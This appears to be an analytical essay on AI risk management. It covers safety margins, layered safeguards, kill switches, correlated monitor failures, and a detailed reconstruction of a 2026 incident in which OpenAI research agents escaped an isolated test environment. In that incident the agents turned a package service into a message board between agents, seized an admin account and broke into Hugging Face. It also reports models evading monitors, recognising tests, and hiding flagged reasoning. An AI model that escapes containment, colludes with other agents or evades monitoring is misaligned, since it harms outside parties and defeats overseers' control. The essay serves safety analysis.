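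Scores are also hard to compare when laboratories use different test texts. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its own internal code. Microsoft could make a direct comparison because it had access to OpenAI's test set and used the same tokens. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For other laboratories, an independent body could keep a secret set of texts and run every model on it. It would have to replace the texts regularly, since a model that has seen a text in training will predict it too well.

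Even a perfectly comparable score would be hard to turn into a safety factor. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, because some of any text is unpredictable. Pachocki expects that as models approach that minimum, smaller improvements in loss will bring larger gains in ability. A gap of 0.02 might then correspond to a small difference in ability at a loss of 0.90 and a large one at 0.70.

### No agreed breaking point

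An engineer can load a beam until it breaks, then compare that load with the one expected in service. Nobody can test the harm from an AI model this way, because the test would cause the harm. A threshold such as 40 hours is therefore a judgement about where serious danger begins, and experts disagree about it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus, which they attribute to the pace of technological change.

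Developers can at least test their safeguards until they fail. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company completed an automated system that searches for ways around its classifiers. The system was meant to match or outdo all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses. The results help show how much attack a safeguard can withstand, but not how much harm would follow if it failed.

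Ability may also grow unevenly. In the worked example it doubles smoothly every four months, but Anthropic's August report warns that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale". This could happen, for example, when a task has many steps. Anterola and colleagues use results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. If a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time and one failure ends the attack, it completes the attack only about 3% of the time. At 98% per step, it completes the attack about 52% of the time. A developer that tracks only completed attacks would see almost no successes and then a sudden jump, so it should also record how far each attempt got.

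Doorn and Hansson's argument for safety factors is one reply to these objections, since AI risk is an obvious example of a danger that can't be assigned a meaningful probability. An AI developer could start from the most capable model it has used safely and allow only small increases in capability beyond it, much as toxicologists start from a dose that did no harm.

This reply justifies having a margin but does not show that any particular margin is adequate. Structural engineers adjusted their safety factors over more than a century of experience with ordinary buildings, whereas AI developers have had only a few years with products that keep changing. A lack of harm so far is also weak evidence of safety, since the Space Shuttle completed 24 flights before Challenger was destroyed on the 25th. A developer should therefore treat its safety factor as a rule for when to act, not as proof that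 models below the trigger are safe.

### Proposals for harmonised thresholds

Anterola and colleagues want all developers to use the same minimum thresholds and measure them the same way, though any company could still set stricter ones. Current thresholds are hard to compare. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm would result, so the same model might cross one company's threshold but not the other's. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

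To put misuse on a common scale, they calculate the expected harm from each type of attack:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals make 100,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success causes $200,000 of harm. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If a public AI model raises the number of attempts to 150,000 and the success rate to 2%, the expected harm rises to $600 million, so the model adds $400 million. If restricting access cut this added harm to a quarter, it would be $100 million. A common threshold could then be set as an amount of added harm, and each developer could meet it with a less capable model, stronger safeguards or tighter access.

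The inputs are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A threshold of 1% extra harm could therefore be anywhere from $1 billion to $10 billion. They describe their other inputs as illustrative, and they find the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support any number. For automated research, they propose a limit based on the observed pace of progress. This avoids estimating harm but, as Anthropic found, may detect an acceleration late.

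A shared formula would still be useful, because auditors could ask every company for the same inputs and see where each had been optimistic, but it would not help with dangers it leaves out. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known risks in predetermined ways, and only two tested for entirely unforeseen ones. A safety factor of 10 against cyber attacks gives no protection against an ability that nobody tests, so developers should reserve some of their testing for open-ended searches and add a threshold when they find a new danger.

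## Layering safeguards at AI developers

Tests can miss some of a model's abilities, so developers also need safeguards that limit the harm from unexpected behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI's safeguards failed to stop agents (AI models that use tools to carry out long tasks) from escaping an isolated test environment and breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then described its safeguards in posts on 18 August and 18 November, presenting them as defence in depth.

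### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's August 2026 post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, names three safeguards. Monitoring detects worrying behaviour so that staff can respond. Alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend, makes harmful actions less likely. Security measures limit what the model can access. OpenAI's November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, adds blocking safeguards, which check user requests and model actions and stop dangerous ones.

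OpenAI relies on different layers of safeguards as a model moves from research to employees and then to the public. The table is based on the summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees use it for real work, outside the isolated environment | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
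| Public release | Customers use it | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the fact |

OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm during research. It trains frontier models without a live internet connection and contains them within a restricted *sandbox*, a virtual machine, and a boundary around the whole computer cluster. Models at this stage have not finished their safety training, and they take a great many actions that no one reviews individually. OpenAI ran 10,000 agents together on one mathematical problem.

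Employees then start using the model with access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Isolation can't do much here because the model needs this access to be useful. OpenAI therefore tests alignment first, partly by replaying records of earlier coding sessions. After public release, it also looks for misuse across several accounts, which might not show up in any single conversation.

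Some models therefore have fewer than four layers to rely on. A model in research depends mainly on two of them, and some tests remove others on purpose. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents in July ran without the cyber safeguards that protect its public products, so that the test would measure their full ability. Isolation had to provide most of the protection that a released model would get from several layers.

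At OpenAI, a model can enter the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is too weak, the company may stop training or withhold the model. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. In the US Navy's submarine programme, any of three independent offices can halt certification, which gives doubters more power than they have at OpenAI.

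OpenAI has also moved towards safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should need structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. It treats a full safety case of the kind used in aviation as a goal. A reviewer of such a document should look for the claim that the layers are independent and ask for the evidence.

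### What Anthropic and Google publish

Anthropic reported similar failures on 30 July. In three incidents, its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, again while running without cyber safeguards for a test. An outside company's test environment had been set up wrongly and let the models reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company has changed its containment and monitoring and developed practices for outside evaluators.

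Google has described several layers of safeguards that protect users of its Gemini agents. According to *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, tasks run on isolated virtual machines, classifiers look for hidden instructions in web pages and emails, and another agent checks proposed actions. Gemini should ask the user before doing anything with a large effect. Because no detector catches every hidden instruction, Google also uses fixed rules outside the model to restrict which web addresses the model can open. These safeguards are for a released product and don't show how Google contains a model in training.

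A wider survey by Duan and colleagues (2026), *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, groups current safeguards into five kinds: filtering the training data, further training, monitoring, access control and testing before release. Filtering resembles inherently safe design, because if a model never learns a dangerous method from its data, less harm results when a classifier misses a request for it.

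### The 30-minute rule

Monitoring prevents harm only if somebody acts on an alert. On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI staff to odd activity. They traced it to agents in a cyber test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The break-in at Hugging Face followed two weeks later.

The August post sets a stricter rule. If the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a fail-safe design because staff have to prove the alert wrong in order to continue.

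OpenAI's rule depends on people doing what the company expects, whereas a dead man's handle stops a train without anyone deciding to stop it. On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in its isolation and contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. Staff stopped the job about two and a half hours after that. If the alert had the highest priority, they exceeded the time limit by about two hours.

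When monitoring detects that a model in research has reached the internet, OpenAI now stops the job automatically as well as calling security staff. The company also built Control Room, a system that can stop any research job from one place (OpenAI, *Control Room*). Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each job has an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. The model stops producing output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If Control Room becomes unavailable, every request is refused.

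That last feature protects only against outages. Like the broken accelerometer on the Boeing 777, Control Room could give a wrong signal instead of none, and let a job continue when it should have stopped. OpenAI does keep checking for models that run outside the system, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

The 35 seconds are also a small part of the total delay. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying, and staff then have another 30 minutes to decide. An agent could keep working for about an hour without anyone breaking the rule. OpenAI is trying to cut the 35 seconds to zero, but making more of the stops automatic would shorten the delay far more.

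False alarms can trigger automatic stops. Suppose that 100 top-priority alerts include two real ones, and that staff can disprove 80 of the 98 false alerts in time. The rule then causes 18 needless pauses and two justified ones. Those needless pauses are worth accepting if a real case could end in a break-in at another company, but researchers who lose a day's work to each pause will want to clear alerts faster. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has not published how often it uses Control Room or how many false alerts have led to a stop. An auditor should ask for both figures and for the number of alerts that staff dismissed but later found to be real.

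### What the layers cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors (*inference* means running a model to produce output). A job that uses 1,000 processors for inference needs about 200 more for monitoring, though the figure varies a great deal between jobs. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) compares this to giving up a fifth of a computing cluster, which is too high because 200 processors out of 1,200 is a sixth, and the estimate leaves out computing that OpenAI does not monitor. A spokesperson said customers would not pay for the monitoring directly.

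The pauses probably cost more. By 18 August, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. This was the first time it had paused parts of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). After the September incident, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it found the cause and added new blocks.

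OpenAI says it faced a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. InfoCom reports that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, but Anthropic said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

After a year without problems, the company will be tempted to cut costs like these by monitoring less. It could justify switching to a cheaper monitor that catches as many recorded incidents and simulated attacks as the old one, but monitoring only half the jobs because nothing has gone wrong would be drift.

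### Whether the layers fail together

Suppose that three layers each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, get past all three. But if a fifth of each layer's misses come from a cause that defeats all of them, the common-cause model used earlier for pumps gives

0.2 × 0.1 + (0.8 × 0.1)³ = 0.0205

or about 2%. Out of 1,000 dangerous actions, about 20 get through instead of one.

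| Layers | Missed by each | Share of misses with a common cause | Missed by all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | none | 0.1% |
| 3 | 10% | a fifth | 2.1% |
| 4 | 10% | a fifth | 2.0% |
| 3 | 5% | a fifth | 1.0% |
| 3 | 10% | a tenth | 1.1% |

As with the pumps, another layer with the same weakness adds almost no protection. Halving the misses that all the layers have in common helps about as much as making every layer twice as good.

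Some layers of safeguards do not back each other up. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes monitoring that starts with *activation probes*, which inspect a model's internal activity, followed by a reviewing model, two further levels of automated investigation and human staff. If each level receives only what the previous one passed on, the later levels cannot catch a case that the probes miss. Three such levels that each miss 10% of the dangerous actions they receive would together catch 0.9³, or 73%, of them. The later levels save money and reduce false alarms. OpenAI also audits ordinary traffic, which protects better against the probes' mistakes because the audits can examine cases that nothing flagged.

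#### Evidence from language models

The most direct evidence on shared errors comes from ordinary test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different companies and architectures.

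*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. It also finds that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Buying a monitoring model from another company may therefore help less than a developer expects.

The 60% can't replace the fifth in the calculation, which needs the share of one layer's misses that the other layers also miss. The 60% measures how often both models give the same answer when both have failed. It also doesn't cover safeguards such as network barriers, which don't answer questions. A developer could measure the right figure by running every layer on the same recorded incidents and simulated attacks and counting the joint misses. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*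 that OpenAI already tests its monitors on such cases, including attempts by advanced agents to evade or disable the monitors.

#### What the layers share

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI was using its GPT-5.4 Thinking model to review the work of its internal coding agents. A coding agent and a monitor from the same company may have learned from much the same text, so the monitor may accept a bad argument for the same reason the agent produced it. Fixed rules such as Google's avoid this problem, but they stop only what the people who wrote them foresaw.

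Training can also make one layer weaken another. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor flags its written reasoning, the model may learn to omit that reasoning without changing its behaviour. The model would then seem better aligned, but the monitor would detect less of its misbehaviour.

Before the July incident, many research jobs at OpenAI shared one internal service for software packages and one login to it. The service linked agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart, and it was also part of the barrier between those agents and the internet. It resembled the basement switchgear at Fukushima, whose failure made well-separated generators useless.

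If the people who design a safeguard also test it and judge its alerts, one mistaken belief can affect all three tasks. OpenAI has agreed to let four outside organisations examine its work. One of them, METR, will assess both alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. These limits matter because outsiders who see only what the company selects may inherit its assumptions.

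OpenAI and Anthropic both removed several safeguards at once to measure what their models could do. Such tests are necessary, but they need stronger isolation than ordinary work does.

#### Making the controls independent

OpenAI concluded in its incident report that the controls that prevent, detect and limit an attack must be independent of one another. In July the company stopped giving new research jobs the shared login. By August it was removing vulnerable shared services and redesigning its networks so that one compromised job or service would not by itself give access to the internet. After the September incident it put blocks in two independent layers.

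These changes address the right problem, but they are designed to withstand any single failure, which is a weaker standard than withstanding a single cause that produces several failures. The September incident happened after the August redesign had begun, so the engineers looking for gaps had missed at least one. Monitoring caught the incident, which is some evidence that the monitoring and the isolation did not depend on the same thing.

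### Agents that look for weak points

Wind loads the strong and weak parts of a bridge alike, and engineers can estimate how often it will exceed a given force. But a capable agent with a difficult task may try one route after another until something works, so the actions that test its safeguards are not a random sample. A safeguard that misses 10% of recorded cases may miss a much larger share of the actions that an agent chooses because earlier ones failed.

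Even if the miss rate stays constant, repeated attempts make a breach more likely. If each attempt has a 2% chance of getting past all three layers, an agent that makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. But blocked attempts also reveal what the agent is trying to do. If the job ends the first time any layer catches an attempt, the agent's chance of success stays at about 2%. A barrier that blocks an action without alerting anyone therefore misses a chance to stop the agent.

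Stopping one agent's job does little if thousands of other agents are working on the same problem and can pass on what the first one learned, as agents did in July. Staff should count blocked attempts across all related jobs and decide beforehand at what count they will stop the whole group.

Steel also behaves the same way in a laboratory as it does in a bridge, whereas a model may recognise a test and act differently. This doesn't always make the model look better in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that were prone to adjust their behaviour to what a test seemed to call for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests could be used to rank models even though they didn't accurately predict how often each would misbehave.

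OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually attack its isolation. Because models from the same family share habits, they are likely to find the weak points that the contained model would find. However, the results apply only to attackers of about the same ability, so OpenAI needs to strengthen and retest the isolation before training goes much further, with a margin for attacks that its current models can't yet devise.

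## Questioning assumptions at AI developers

OpenAI's isolation failed in July 2026 after more than six weeks of signs that it was not working. Staff noticed several of these signs at the time but let the work continue or fixed only part of the problem. OpenAI's incident report gives enough dates to trace what people believed at each stage and who knew what.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in an environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet, though agents could download software packages through an internal service. Agents in separate runs were not supposed to communicate. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release.

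### Signs and responses from May to July

On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a task that depended on files it could not reach. It tried to get out through the package service and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the service asking for a file it lacked. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet.

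An internal team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access at about that time. OpenAI does not say in its report what the team did about them. The team may have considered them an oddity of one training run, since nobody knew of any harm.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert because something was scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had taken control of the service the day before, but nobody discovered this for another nine days.

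The agents' activity overloaded the service, which crashed on 4 July. The next day responders found an unauthorised administrator account and took the service offline. They removed the agents' shared login, blocked the known weak points, and started a rebuilt version. The leaders of incident detection and response still did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered, although the people who handled the June alert had seen it.

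OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, apparently believing that the repair had restored the isolation. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, this time through a flaw nobody had known about. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tasks, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff back to ExploitGym, and they began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. The following day they found that credentials the agents had collected matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

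OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim is plausible but easy to make, because OpenAI improved the monitoring after learning what the agents had done.

The delay also affected the model itself, because a model in training can learn to use a gap in its isolation. The research model's training overlapped with the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply as training went on.

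### An assumption register for the test

The register below illustrates what OpenAI could have written before it ran the test. It is based on the incident report and is not a record that OpenAI kept. The owners named in it are suggestions. The last column shows whether each signpost had appeared by 11 July, when the break-in began.

| Assumption | Owner | Signpost | Preset action | Had it appeared? |
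|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can't reach the internet | Head of research infrastructure | A connection to an address that nobody approved | Stop all runs until somebody outside the team has tried to escape from the environment | Yes, by 26 May, and staff noticed at about that time |
| The package service only supplies software | Engineer who runs the service | An agent writes a file there | Read the file the same day and remove the agents' permission to write | Yes, on 20 April |
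| Agents in separate runs can't communicate | Leader of the test | One agent leaves a message for another | Stop every run that shares the service and tell the head of security | Yes, on 12 May, and staff noticed by late May |
| Agents won't use other people's accounts | Head of security | An agent uses a credential that OpenAI did not give it | Stop the run and warn the account's owner | Yes, on 13 May, in a training run |
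| Every task has a solution of the intended kind | Designer of the test | No model solves a task in many attempts | Remove the task or shorten the time allowed | Unclear, because OpenAI gives only a later count |
| Staff will stop a run that crosses a boundary | Security executive | Staff confirm a crossing and let the run continue | Have somebody outside the research team review the decision within an hour | Yes, on 27 June |
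| The repair has restored the isolation | Engineer who did not make the repair | An unapproved connection after the restart | Shut down again and look for further gaps | Yes, on 8 July, but nobody acted on it |

The assumption that tasks can be solved is easy to overlook because it seems to concern the test's quality, not its safety. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. An agent that can't succeed honestly but has been trained not to give up has a strong reason to look for another way to succeed.

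Some of the preset actions would have taken very little effort. The first known file that an agent wrote to the service, on 20 April, was probably uninteresting. But the note of 12 May began "Agent seeks", and anyone who read it would have seen that one agent was trying to contact others.

The register would have mattered most on 5 July, because its first entry would have required someone outside the team to attack the repaired environment before the tests resumed. The agents found a way out within about a day of the restart, so similar agents would probably have found one in a trial of similar length. For the trial, OpenAI would have needed to physically disconnect the environment from the real internet and connect it to a dummy instead, so that an escape did no harm.

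### Allowing for hindsight

It is easier to write a good register after a disaster, and every signpost in the table is there because somebody now knows where the agents went. A fairer test is whether the staff could have written each entry in April. The entries about the internet, the package service and separate runs pass because they restate how OpenAI had designed the environment. The entry about other people's accounts is more doubtful, since few people would then have expected an agent to search the web for a stranger's credentials.

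Staff also had to distinguish these signals from many others. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* says OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including attempts to escape test environments and evade monitoring. If the companies stopped all work after each incident, they would have little time for anything else.

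The measure of evidence that Bloomfield and Rushby describe helps to separate weak signals from strong ones. Scanning a network is normal behaviour for an agent in a cyber test. If 60% of harmless tests would set off a scanning alert, compared with 90% of tests in which agents were escaping, the alert's weight is the difference between those rates divided by their sum, which is 0.3 ÷ 1.5, or 0.2. The on-call staff would have been right not to stop the test on that evidence alone. But they then found agents using a shared service to reach other parts of the network. If this happens in 5% of harmless tests and 90% of tests in which agents are escaping, its weight is 0.85 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.9. These percentages are guesses, but the second finding would be strong evidence on almost any reasonable figures.

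Some of these decisions are therefore easier than others to excuse as mistakes that were obvious only in hindsight. The team that noticed the problem in May had seen a strange event with no known harm. The responders in June had direct evidence that the environment was not isolated, and they could have understood it at the time. By then people at OpenAI had known about the message board for a month without an accident, which is how normalisation of deviance usually begins. The restart on 7 July is harder to judge because the engineers had made a real repair, but they had tested it only briefly and did not know that agents had been sharing what they learned.

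### The same assumption at other companies

Anthropic, Meta and Google also ran tests in 2026 in environments they wrongly believed were isolated. At two of the three, the failure came through the same contractor. If several developers rely on one company to build their test environments, a single mistake by that company can expose them all, creating a common-cause failure across the industry.

In OpenAI's incidents, the agents had to break through a barrier, whereas in Anthropic's, the contractor had supplied an environment that was open to the internet. A developer can detect an open connection in a minute by running a short program in the environment that tries to contact an outside address, and should do so before every test instead of relying on the contractor's word. Weaknesses that let a capable agent break through a barrier are much harder to detect, and finding them takes an attack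 by agents of similar ability.

Developers should expect AI agents to try to escape their sandboxes. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to do so in 1.5% of test runs. If that rate applied to 100 independent runs, the chance of at least one attempt would be 78%. The rate will depend on the tasks and instructions, but developers should enter the assumption that no agent will try to escape in a register only if their plan would still work if the assumption were false.

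### Safety cases for training

A register would have shown that several assumptions behind the July test were failing, but somebody still had to decide whether the test could go ahead. OpenAI's September proposal is about this kind of decision. It would require structured safety documents before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

A safety case for the July test might have started with the claim that the test would harm nobody outside OpenAI. This could rest on the claims that agents could not reach the internet and that staff would stop any that did before they caused damage. The network settings would be evidence for the first of these two claims. An undercutting defeater is that the settings covered direct connections but not a route through the package service. The internet access in May is a rebutting defeater, because it is direct evidence that agents could reach the internet.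 Before running the test, OpenAI would have had to resolve both defeaters, or somebody would have had to accept the remaining doubt openly.

A safety case is harder to maintain during training because the model keeps changing. An aircraft's wing has much the same strength in its second month of service as in its first, but a model may learn in its second month of training to do something the safety case assumed it couldn't. The evidence should therefore expire, for example after a set amount of further training or as soon as a monitor records a new kind of behaviour.

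OpenAI says that a full safety case is still only a goal. This is honest, since nobody can yet provide strong evidence about how a very capable model will behave, but it leaves a company free to continue with an incomplete document. A reviewer should ask what the company will do if a claim has no good evidence, because if training goes ahead anyway, the document only records the risk and does not control it.

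Specialists in safety cases have also criticised how the AI field uses the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue for rethinking the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. Their definition ties a safety case to deployment in a given context.

A safety case applies only "in a given context", so one written for a public product would not have covered the agents in the July incident. It would have covered a model with its normal safeguards, but the July agents ran without OpenAI's production instructions and tools, and the main model was never going to be a product. OpenAI found that those instructions and tools could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test.

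OpenAI's general rules had a similar gap. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's assessment of catastrophic risks to models it has released, but only "in some cases" to models it uses internally. A developer that assesses a model mainly before release assumes that the model can do little harm until then. That assumption should also be recorded in a register, and the July incident showed that it is false.

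### Whether OpenAI's culture is to blame

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major launches, thinks better documents will not be enough. He resigned after three and a half years at the company and explained why in *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He considers his former colleagues clever and well-meaning, but thinks they rush from one launch to the next without enough care.

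Robinson mainly criticises *iterative deployment*, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as systems become more capable. He wants laboratories to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy and planning that one human error does not cause a disaster.

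He also wants them to hire people who know how to do this. The AI industry blogger thezvi quotes Robinson as saying that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

*Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports an earlier complaint like Robinson's, from Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment and criticised its safety culture when he left. People who resign in protest are not a fair sample of a company's staff. But Robinson's work let him see closely how launches were prepared, and the events of May to July are consistent with his account of a company that fixes problems as they appear.

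#### The defence of iterative deployment

An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon calls iterative deployment a massive success. Roon argues that if AI has now become too dangerous to scale much further, OpenAI will have learned this through iterative deployment. Other industries have learned in a similar way. Rocket engineers, for example, removed each unexpected cause of failure after it appeared.

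That method works when each failure is limited and somebody survives to learn from it. Suppose every major launch of an AI system has a 10% chance of a serious failure. Over 12 launches, the chance of at least one serious failure is 72%. That risk may be acceptable if the failure is a faulty chatbot that the company can withdraw in an hour, but it is far too high if the failure could be irreversible.

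Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, said he regretted helping to spread the idea. He still thinks companies should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way. He objects to releasing systems with flaws the company already knows about, which speeds up releases without teaching anybody much.

Brundage's distinction fits the July incident well, even though OpenAI was testing a model rather than releasing one. The company could not have learned about the second flaw in its package service from the first break-in alone. But it already knew in June that agents were using the service to get around their isolation, and there were safer ways to learn most of what it learned by letting the run continue. Hugging Face, which bore much of the harm, had not agreed to take part in the experiment.

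#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI said it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, it also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. eWeek reported that OpenAI had already tightened its isolation and network access in August.

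The pauses are expensive, and they are good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes put safety ahead of speed. But the longest ones came after agents had escaped. The claim that OpenAI's models never become more capable than it can manage is also hard to reconcile with what happened in July, when one of them broke out of an environment OpenAI considered secure.

Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, expressed more sympathy for Robinson than the official statement did. He called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct", and said that practices that were good enough for the models of 2025 can no longer prevent serious incidents. The dispute inside the company may therefore be more about how fast it should change than whether it should.

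#### Whether nuclear plants are a good model

*AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* quotes Robinson as asking for "something much closer to perfection the first time". Fukushima and the 2025 Washington collision show that nuclear power and aviation have not achieved this, and both industries learned many of their best practices from earlier disasters.

That history is a reason for AI companies to hire people from these industries, so that the companies can learn the lessons without repeating the accidents. An auditor from the US Navy's submarine safety programme would have recognised much of what went wrong in July. The people who ran the test also advised on whether it should stop, or at least no independent office had to agree that it could continue. Leaders in July were still unaware of something responders had known in June. OpenAI restarted the work before anyone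 had shown that the repaired barrier would hold.

A more serious objection is that these practices depend on knowledge that AI developers lack. Nuclear engineers can calculate how much heat a reactor produces after shutdown and design the cooling to match, but nobody can calculate how a new model will behave. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* describes Robinson's own worry that models may recognise a test, behave well in it, and then act differently in real use.

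thezvi therefore considers Robinson's proposals a great improvement but not nearly enough for systems more intelligent than people. On this view, Robinson is asking for the culture that laboratories needed six months ago. A well-run laboratory could still follow every procedure and build a model that defeats all of them.

Robinson largely agrees about the science. Besides outside expertise, he asks for new research to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, and he wants it done before anyone builds significantly more capable systems. In an interview on The Ezra Klein Show, he said that alignment is a problem of science, not engineering, because "we don't know how".

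The objection is right that good procedures cannot replace this missing knowledge. But they can prevent failures like the one in July, which involved a shared login, a misjudged alert and a hurried restart. They can also show a company when it has reached the limit of its knowledge. If nobody can write a convincing safety case for a more capable model, the usual engineering response is to keep using the present one until somebody can.

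### Challenge from outside

According to a Chinese account of his essay, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, Robinson concluded that the push for safety has to come from outside the companies because people inside are too busy to consider major changes. The July incident gives some support to this, because OpenAI learned that its agents had broken into another company only after the victim announced it.

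OpenAI then brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings, and asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess the agents' behaviour independently. A review after an accident can correct a company's account of it, but happens too late to stop a test.

*Embedded evaluators* are outside experts who work within a company and can see its work as it happens. They are meant to help earlier. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced models and said his company would bring in third-party evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the plan and pledged to do the same.

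The promise has led to some work, but less than the word "embedded" suggests. METR has examined Anthropic's internal data, but when OpenAI announced its agreement with outside assessors, METR had yet to review the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Examining data that a company has prepared is useful, but assessors who do only that are not present when an alert arrives.

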